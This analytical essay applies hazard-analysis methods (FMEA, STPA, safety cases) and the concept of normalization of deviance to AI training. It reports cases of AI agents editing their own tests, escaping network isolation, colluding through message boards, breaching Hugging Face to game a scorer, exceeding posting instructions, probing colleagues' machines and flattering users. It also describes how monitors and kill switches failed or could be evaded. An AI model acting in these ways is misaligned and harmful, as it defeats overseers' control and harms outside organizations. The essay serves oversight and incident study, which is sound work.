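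### Listing the parts that can fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military adopted in the 1940s, analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, along with each failure's causes and effects and how it would be detected. They often rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three ratings and address the failures with the highest products first.

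Suppose Tom's company does this for the computers that run its training. A network filter that stops filtering rates 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, and multiplying these gives 144. A log disk that fills up rates 4, 6 and 3, which gives 72. A catastrophic failure that is very unlikely and fairly hard to notice might rate 10, 1 and 7, which gives 70 and would rank it below the full disk. In 2019, American and German carmakers replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity more weight.

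FMEA is good at finding weak parts, but it might not have found the fault in Tom's first run, when his model edited its own tests. No part had failed. The scoring program counted passed tests correctly, and the files were editable because Tom had left them that way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets FMEA aside because it is less suited to risks that arise from how parts interact.

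### Following who controls what

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. Analysts look for ways that people, teams or programs could fail to keep a process within safe limits, even if every part works. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected will not accept, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Each hazard implies a constraint, which is a rule that keeps the system out of that state.
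2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each order, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it at all, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. They trace how each unsafe order could come about, for example through a false belief, a missing report or conflicting goals.

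Suppose Tom's company plans a reinforcement learning run to have a model practise fixing software with tools. The reviewers name two losses: harm to people outside the company, and a trained model the company cannot trust. One hazard is that the run can reach a system nobody has approved for it. The corresponding constraint is that the run may reach only approved systems and must stop if it reaches any other.

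The reviewers then draw the control structure. A research director approves the run and sets its deadline. Tom starts it, changes it and reads its scores. A platform team sets its permissions and network rules. An on-call engineer receives alerts from a monitoring program and can pause the run. When the reviewers add feedback to the drawing, they see that the network filter records every blocked connection but nobody receives the record, which is why Tom missed his two. They found this gap without predicting that a model would try to connect to anything.

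Next they go through the orders one at a time. For "pause the run", they might write:

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The engineer lets the run continue after it reaches an unapproved system |
| Giving it does harm | The pause also shuts down the monitoring program and loses its records |
| It comes too late | The engineer pauses the run an hour after the alert |
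| It ends too soon | Tom restarts the run before anyone has found the cause |

A run could be paused late for several reasons, and each needs a different safeguard. If the engineer slept through the alert, the run should pause automatically when nobody answers. If she thought only the director could stop it, she needs written authority to do so herself. If she had seen 30 false alarms that week, the monitoring program should raise fewer of them. If the director had told everyone that the deadline could not move, better software will not solve the problem.

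### What reviewers found on AI projects

Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues published two early studies in 2023. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, they interviewed 30 people in industry about how they managed social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The team concluded that the methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. First reactions can't show that a method works, so for *Beyond the ML Model* the team applied both methods to the development of a text-to-image system. They found hazards in how its models affected one another, in how people used the product and in how development teams worked together, most of which a benchmark on the finished model would miss.

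Mylius studied a case closer to frontier AI, working alone on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He used a scenario that Tomek Korbak and colleagues had published, in which a company gives internal research tasks to an agent it does not trust and relies on monitoring programs, a human auditor and a team that can shut the agent down. Mylius listed 18 hazards and at least 24 control actions (the orders in the control structure), then examined four unsafe ones in detail.

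In one scenario Mylius identified, staff detect a data theft but shut the agent down late. They let it finish a high-priority project first because security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody has arranged to check that it worked. Testing the agent's abilities would reveal neither problem. But Korbak's team had published only a sketch, which is easier to find gaps in than a finished review, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems.

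Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside an imaginary developer built from real companies' public documents. They first checked those documents for gaps and found about 50. For example, the documents mention a power to pause or restrict an agent but not who holds it, and identify who can widen an agent's deployment but not who can narrow it. The companies may have settled these matters internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

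Using STPA, the team found that an order to shut the agent down could come too late, even if everyone made the right decision, because a warning waited in a queue or approval took too long. They also used FRAM to look for trouble in the ordinary variation of work. This analysis suggested that a company's controls could weaken together. Over several months, staff might add exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything and ask the same number of reviewers to read more code. Each change would be reasonable by itself, but all of them would reduce the chance of catching a problem. A new model could also make the monitoring outdated overnight.

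Human review has a weakness too, because the agent submits an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation may only check that the two match. These problems all involve more than the model, so model tests would not reveal them. But the team had no internal records and did not confirm that any of the problems occurs at a real company.

### What a review costs and who checks it

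Mylius does not say how long his own analysis took, but he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to make a service more reliable. Google claims that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took five months of one person's work, which costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

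The benefit is less certain, because the cause of an incident is easier to find after it has happened and the Google service was not a new AI model. A research team that changes its run every week would also have to keep updating the analysis. With 24 control actions, the third step alone involves 96 questions. Mylius expects companies to reuse much of the work and use language models for part of it. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to propose and group scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

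They also say that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. A company could measure this by having two teams review the same run separately. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Biologists estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals, and the same method would put the total number of hazards at 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. The teams have found 36 different hazards, so about four are missing. If only six hazards were on both lists, the estimate would be 120, and the teams would have found just 48. The estimate is accurate only if the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Some hazards would occur to nobody, so the true total is probably higher. But managers who saw a small overlap would at least know not to rely on one team's list.

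### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The argument applies only to that setting, so a good case for training a model with no internet access does not show that the model is safe on a customer's computer.

Mylius shows how to build a safety case from STPA. The main claim is that the system is safe enough in its setting. The writers of the case support this by arguing, for each loss, that it will not happen because controls prevent the hazards that could cause it. They then go through the ways those controls could fail and give evidence for each safeguard. If an incident discredits a piece of evidence, staff can see which claims depended on it.

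OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed on 28 September 2026 that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Shortly before, an agent in training had bypassed its network restrictions. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, but describes that goal as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

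The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should clean their training tasks so that models are not rewarded for cheating, and should track whether models recognize when they are being tested. They should also attack their own barriers to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. A live monitoring system should alert someone on call and be able to pause a run.

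The proposal would also have several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review each case, and each could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. A run would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. These rules answer two of the questions that Carlucci and colleagues could not answer from public documents: who can stop the work, and what happens if they respond too slowly. Individual vetoes are safer than a majority vote because one worried manager is enough to stop a run. But all the managers listed work for the company, and they may all rely on the same mistaken report.

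Research leaders would also answer for safety cases and incident responses in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to care about safety, but also a reason to discourage reports if every incident counted against them. OpenAI could avoid this by judging leaders on how quickly they disclose and fix problems rather than on how many their teams report.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to a model that staff were already using. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further. The company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the September proposal would be enough, but wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that carrying it out in full would put developers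 "miles ahead" of where they were.

OpenAI later proposed that every developer show adequate safeguards before its models cross agreed capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains come largely from reinforcement learning, the training stage that the September guidelines were meant to make safer. OpenAI would therefore also need the other evaluations it wants to use. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

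### Evidence that could support a case

In August, OpenAI had already delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run to collect evidence from smaller runs and tests of its safeguards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Small runs are useful evidence about a training method, but less useful for predicting what a stronger model will do.

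Containment is easier to test. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their barriers or contact agents meant to be isolated from them. If the models fail, the barriers probably hold against models of that strength. The model in training may become stronger than its testers, so staff would have to repeat the test with newer copies during the run.

A company can test its monitoring by replaying old incidents. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. It reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. Even if such a system caught all of 20 old incidents, its true miss rate for similar incidents could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. The test also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed at the time, which are the most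 important ones for monitoring to catch.

Drills can show how quickly staff stop a run. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Under the August rules, however, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The 35-second halt is therefore the smallest part of a delay that could last an hour. Pausing on the alert and investigating afterwards would save up to 30 minutes.

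Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also said in August that a significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold until they met its new security standard. A company that accepts this extra computing and delay probably treats these safeguards as more than a formality.

### Hazards that nobody can list

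Hazard review seems to require assumption 2, that people can list the main hazards before work begins. But nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do, so any list may omit the hazard that matters most. OpenAI concedes part of this objection in its remark about new complexity at each level of capability.

Reviewers can reply that they don't have to predict a model's behaviour to limit its effects. Virologists who receive an unknown and possibly deadly virus handle it under the strictest containment until they know more. Similarly, a developer can list the systems a run may reach, the permissions it has and the most harm it could do with them. OpenAI's decision to train frontier models without live internet access follows this approach, because the restriction holds whatever the model might do online. Kroll and colleagues also prefer to design hazards out of a system when possible,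 because that leaves people less to control.

This reply is good but limited, because reviewers also have to list every route out and can miss one. In the September escape, an agent got out through a badly configured service for looking up internet addresses. But people understand computer networks much better than models, so a list of routes is more likely to be complete than a list of behaviours, and staff can test it.

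A model without a network connection can still cause harm through its work, such as faulty code or flawed training data. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would track where a model's output goes so that they can remove its effects later. This works for a dataset but is harder once engineers have built other software on the faulty code.

Most importantly, limiting a model's access makes it less useful. An employee's agent needs the company's code and messages to do its job. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment once models have this access, so it then needs evidence about how the model behaves. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest early in training and weakest once a model is widely used.

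People may also fail to recognize a hazard they have already named. Kroll and colleagues describe a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill patients were. Black patients had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the system underestimated their needs.

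### Paperwork without effect

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Mylius cites the review as a reason to keep STPA focused on action.

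Kroll and colleagues warn that people may do risk management for its own sake and stop asking whether it reduces risk. A developer would be especially prone to this if it wrote its safety case after booking the chips and announcing the model. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce safety cases that give high confidence if AI advances quickly, because security and scheming models are such hard problems. If he is right, an honest developer would often conclude that its evidence is too weak, and one that never does probably isn't looking hard enough.

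Managers can check whether reviews have any effect by recording what each one changed, such as a removed permission or a delayed run. Outside auditors could then compare the written safeguards with the ones in use. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could also become a checkbox exercise. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. If safety cases followed the same rule, staff would have to review them again whenever the model, tools or network access changed.

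None of the trials described here counted AI incidents before and after a review, so none links hazard review to fewer incidents. Google's estimate comes closest, but it concerns an ordinary service and relies on hindsight. A developer could run a better test by introducing reviews in 20 randomly chosen teams a year before another 20, but serious incidents would be too rare to compare. If each team had a 5 percent chance of one in a year, and reviews halved that chance, the expected difference between the groups would be half an incident.

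The developer would have to count more frequent events, such as blocked connections and edits to test files. Software should count them, because a rise in staff reports may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

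## Incident reports and the acceptance of known flaws

A company can count every blocked connection and edited test file and still come to accept them. Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA kept launching space shuttles with seals that its engineers knew were not working as designed. Critics now apply the term to AI developers, often loosely, but the incident reports of 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to check where it fits.

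### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, and engineers from NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, took the joints apart. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, they found that gas had eaten into an O-ring.

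The engineers worked out how deep the damage could go, tested rings cut more deeply than that, and found that these still sealed. They also believed that the second ring would hold if the first one failed, so they judged the damage acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When more rings came back damaged in 1984, the damage was within the limits they had calculated, which seemed to confirm their analysis. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had got past a first ring. They accepted this too, because the second ring had held.

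Vaughan found the same sequence in one launch decision after another. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally recorded it as a problem, analysed it, formally accepted the risk and launched again. They treated each safe return as evidence for their analysis, and judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

Kroll and colleagues write that people knew about the hazards behind such disasters but did not act on them. NASA's engineers did act, and their own tests and calculations persuaded them that the joint was safe. Vaughan therefore rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The managers followed NASA's rules, and several levels of management reviewed each acceptance. In her account, schedule and budget pressure mattered mainly by shaping what everybody regarded as enough proof.

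The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. But foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to see foam loss as a repair job between flights. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's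 wing in orbit, they had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although managers should have had to show that it was safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that NASA had treated a developmental vehicle as an operational one. An airline mechanic can call a dent routine because airliners have made millions of flights and the manufacturer knows how such dents affect a plane. The shuttles had made only 112 flights before Columbia's last one, so NASA knew that foam strikes had not yet destroyed a shuttle but much less about the damage they could do.

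### Four tests

Vaughan does not offer a checklist, but her account suggests four tests:

1. A standard existed before the event.
2. Someone recorded a departure from it.
3. People with authority over the work reinterpreted the departure as acceptable.
4. The departure happened again without known harm, and they took this as reassurance.

The tests separate normalization of deviance from two things that can look like it from outside.

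| Test | Normalization of deviance | Ignorance | Openly accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Existed | May have existed | Existed |
| Departure | Someone recorded it | Nobody noticed it | Someone recorded or predicted it |
| Reinterpretation | People decided it was not dangerous | None | None, because people still called it dangerous and gave a reason for going ahead |
| Repetition without harm | Became evidence of safety | Went unnoticed | Was not the reason for going ahead |

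When Tom's model tried to connect to an outside computer and nobody read the record, his company was ignorant of the attempt. If a colleague had seen blocked connections in every run and noted each time that the filter was working as intended, the company would have been normalizing them. If a director had written that the next run might reach an outside computer but that the result was worth the danger, she would have accepted the risk openly.

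An investigator cannot tell from a signature alone why people accepted a known flaw. NASA's paperwork described the O-rings as an accepted risk, but managers accepted that risk because they believed the damage could not get much worse. Investigators therefore have to find out what reasons people gave, and companies seldom publish them.

### A model that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision.

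OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the company's launch process didn't test for it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Several training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

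Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision, so readers can't tell which managers made it.

This case passes the first test and at most half of the second, since a feeling that something is off is not a record of a departure from the Model Spec. It fails the third because OpenAI's managers seem to have thought the evidence of a problem was too weak, not that flattery was harmless. There is also no sign that OpenAI had seen the same flaw in earlier updates and released them anyway.

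The release resembles the night before the Challenger launch more than the years leading up to it. In both cases, experts were uneasy but had no numbers to support them, and managers trusted the numbers they had. OpenAI's remedy addresses this problem by promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. The promise matters most when the metrics look very good. Outsiders would rarely hear about a launch that was stopped because someone had doubts.

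### A long-running model that staff paused

In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The problems were easy to recognize. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it published them on GitHub, a public website, as the benchmark's instructions told entrants to do. It also looked for ways around its restrictions where earlier models had given up.

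OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It recorded the departure from its standard and stopped the work before it knew of any serious harm, rather than coming to accept the departure as normal.

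When OpenAI replayed old incidents to test its new safeguards, it judged every case they missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, the model explored computers it had no good reason to enter, and tried but failed to enter some used for other employees' work. OpenAI may be right that this did little harm. But if nobody has to act on "low severity" cases, staff may put more and more problems in that category, as NASA did with foam. OpenAI could guard against this by limiting how many such cases it will tolerate in a month and having someone outside the project grade them.

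### Two months of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do, but they were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lets readers trace who knew what.

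| 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages and later reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both around 26 May | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run | On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and moving through the network | They advised that stopping the run was not required |
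| 4–6 July | Agents' activity knocked out a shared software service | Responders found that agents had taken control of it | They rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its maker |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Leaders of incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board | They let the work restart with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody | Nothing |
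| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | Investigators linked the agents to the attack | They stopped the ExploitGym runs |

The case clearly meets the first two tests. The agents' isolation was a standard, and staff recorded departures from it at least three times before the attack. The third test is harder to judge. The on-call staff who let the run continue knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, so they accepted a departure they had identified. OpenAI's account gives no reason for their advice. They may have thought odd behaviour was to be expected in a hacking test, which would be the kind of reinterpretation Vaughan described. They may also have thought that the agents were contained, or that they themselves lacked the authority to stop the run.

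The response in early July also resembles NASA's treatment of foam. Responders found a serious problem and repaired the software that the agents had exploited. The agents' habit of looking for a way out was also a problem, but it was still there when the evaluations restarted the next day. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this habit. Rewarding a behaviour makes it more common, which is a simpler explanation than saying that the model had normalized deviance. Vaughan's theory concerns people who know the standard and persuade one another that it still holds.

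On the fourth test, more than six weeks passed between the unauthorized internet access of 26 May and the attack, and OpenAI knew of no harm to outsiders in that time. But the leaders who could have changed the whole programme knew too little for this to reassure them. Vaughan called a similar problem at NASA "structural secrecy", in which an organization's division of work keeps people from seeing the whole danger, even if nobody hides anything. The breach therefore shows the beginnings of normalization among some staff and ignorance among their leaders. Six weeks is also short compared with the four years NASA's engineers took to grow used to damaged rings.

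OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart after an incident of this kind. This would address a gap in its account of July, which does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July.

### What Anthropic did not know and what it changed

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta made a similar admission about its own testing.

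A misconfigured evaluation implies a standard, since somebody intended a different configuration. But no published evidence indicates that anyone at Anthropic noticed any of the break-ins before the review uncovered them. On that evidence, the case fails the second test and is one of ignorance. Three months of ignorance is still a safety failure, but it calls for better detection, whereas normalization calls for someone to question a judgement that staff have already made.

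A smaller incident illustrates the difference. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a made-up tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, where a spam filter caught it. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the city sharply criticised the two-month gap, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*. Most of that gap passed before Anthropic noticed the incident. The company then took nine days to report it, which is slow but a different fault.

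In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders can judge this decision more easily because the company made it in public. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old policy was a standard, and changing it required board approval.

Anthropic accepted this risk openly. It had not recorded that it was breaking the pledge, and the new condition depends on what its rivals are doing, so it does not indicate whether the danger has fallen. Critics could read both versions and object, which nobody outside NASA could do with its O-ring reviews. Even so, if Anthropic continues work that the old policy would have stopped, it will not be departing from any standard, and an auditor who applies the first test will find nothing to report. Companies that weaken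 a rule should keep measuring themselves against the old one for a few years and publish the result.

### Whether the term covers too much

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, made the best-known attempt to apply Vaughan's term to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses it to describe gradual, systemic over-reliance on language models' output, especially in agents. He is concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Willison (2025), in a note with the same heading, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care until an attack causes headline-grabbing economic harm.

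Rehberger is right that a record without attacks may mislead people here, and the reason is stronger than in NASA's case. An attacker, unlike cold weather, can choose the most damaging time, leaving a weakness alone until somebody connects the agent to a bank account. Years without an attack may therefore only mean that there was little worth stealing.

But over-reliance on an agent is deviance only if it departs from an existing rule. If a company never had a rule about checking an agent's work, the accurate complaint is that it should have had one. The term fits a company that requires an employee to approve each of an agent's commands, finds that employees approve everything without reading, and decides that this is fine because nothing has gone wrong. Both companies are in danger, but only the second has evidence of the problem in its own files that it could act on.

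Luu's *Normalization of deviance* applies the term more broadly, to strange habits that people in software companies regard as normal. One of his examples is a pleasant employer that loses perhaps half of its new hires within a year. Luu makes a good point about how quickly people get used to things, but if the term covers staff turnover, corner-cutting and every rushed launch, it no longer helps an investigator decide what to look for.

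David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI is a useful test of where the limit lies. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises him as saying that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and mentions a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A company that works this way may be reckless, but if it does fix each problem, it is not learning to live with any of them. Robinson's charge therefore differs from Vaughan's and needs different evidence.

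### Pauses and a shelved release

The best evidence against normalization is that both companies stopped valuable work. OpenAI shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face breach by late July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

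An organization that pauses after an accident may still keep the habits that caused it. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joints, but the Columbia board found that the habits behind the first accident had survived. Almost any organization will stop after a public disaster. Normalization shows in how people respond to a departure from the standard that has not hurt anyone yet, so a pause before harm is better evidence than a pause after it that an organization has not normalized its known flaws.

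OpenAI's strongest defence is therefore its handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had a standard, recorded that the model fell short of it, and refused to call the shortfall acceptable, although it could lose customers because of the delay. The decision covered public release, so it does not settle how much the model may do inside the company.

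AI Central notes that OpenAI kept all its commercial products running during the September pause, and quotes executive Mark Chen as saying that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot". In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cited the pause as an example of responsible behaviour while both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking public favour and new capital. A company can benefit from a precaution it takes sincerely, so its motive matters less than whether the work was safer when it resumed.

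The evidence on that point is mixed. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new barriers, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and testing. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

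Employees do not seem to have got used to the danger either. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, many employees no longer believed that their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely, and some of the debate was about whether to train new ones at all. But managers can still overrule staff who have doubts, as Thiokol's managers did the night before the Challenger launch.

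Executives may be closer to accepting the risk, though not openly. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that leaders at several AI companies were privately planning for public anger after a large AI-related event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Planning for disasters is prudent, but if executives privately think one is likely and continue, the people who would lose power or water have had no chance to object. That chance is the main reason open acceptance is better than normalization.

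### Hindsight and self-reporting

Readers of the table of events at OpenAI know the outcome, but the staff on call on 27 June did not. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If, for example, its security staff had investigated 400 alerts that year and 399 had been false alarms, letting one more run continue would have been an ordinary decision that turned out badly.

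This defence works for the alert but less well for what the staff found when they investigated it. They learned that agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network, which departed from the standard regardless of what happened next. A fair test of a decision is to give experienced people the same facts without the outcome, mixed in with cases that ended well, and ask which runs they would stop. OpenAI could do this with its own records.

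Remedies also tend to look more effective in hindsight. OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. But the company had already studied that incident closely and used it to improve its detection of such behaviour, so its system should do well on this case, though the next incident may look different.

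Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. The main exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

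The investigators could not answer the question that matters most here, because OpenAI's own response was outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the starting date as 26 June, but virtually all the records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. Both periods begin after the May warnings, which the investigators did not examine. Greenblatt writes in his shorter post on the investigation that they also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own inquiry.

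OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The three say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American accident investigator. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation should include the minutes and messages in which people decided to continue, because those would reveal normalization.

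### The missing count of uneventful runs

Before the Challenger launch, engineers looked for a link between cold and O-ring damage by comparing only the flights that had damage. These had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage, and the link appeared. Only three of the 20 warmer flights had damaged rings, compared with all four of the coldest.

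Almost nobody outside the AI companies can compare the number of incidents with the total number of runs. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them unpublished and not known to have caused tangible harm. If there were 30,000 incidents, one run in 100 went wrong if the total was three million runs, but only one in 100,000 if it was three billion. AI Central complains that news coverage ignores the times AI systems work without trouble, which is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a list of incidents as a measure of risk.

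A low incident rate would not settle whether a known flaw is acceptable, because the harm per incident also matters and some incidents go unnoticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, often long after it happened. According to AI Central, Wikimedia believes that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage of its Wikidata service in May. If so, the agents did more harm in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach than OpenAI's staff could have known.

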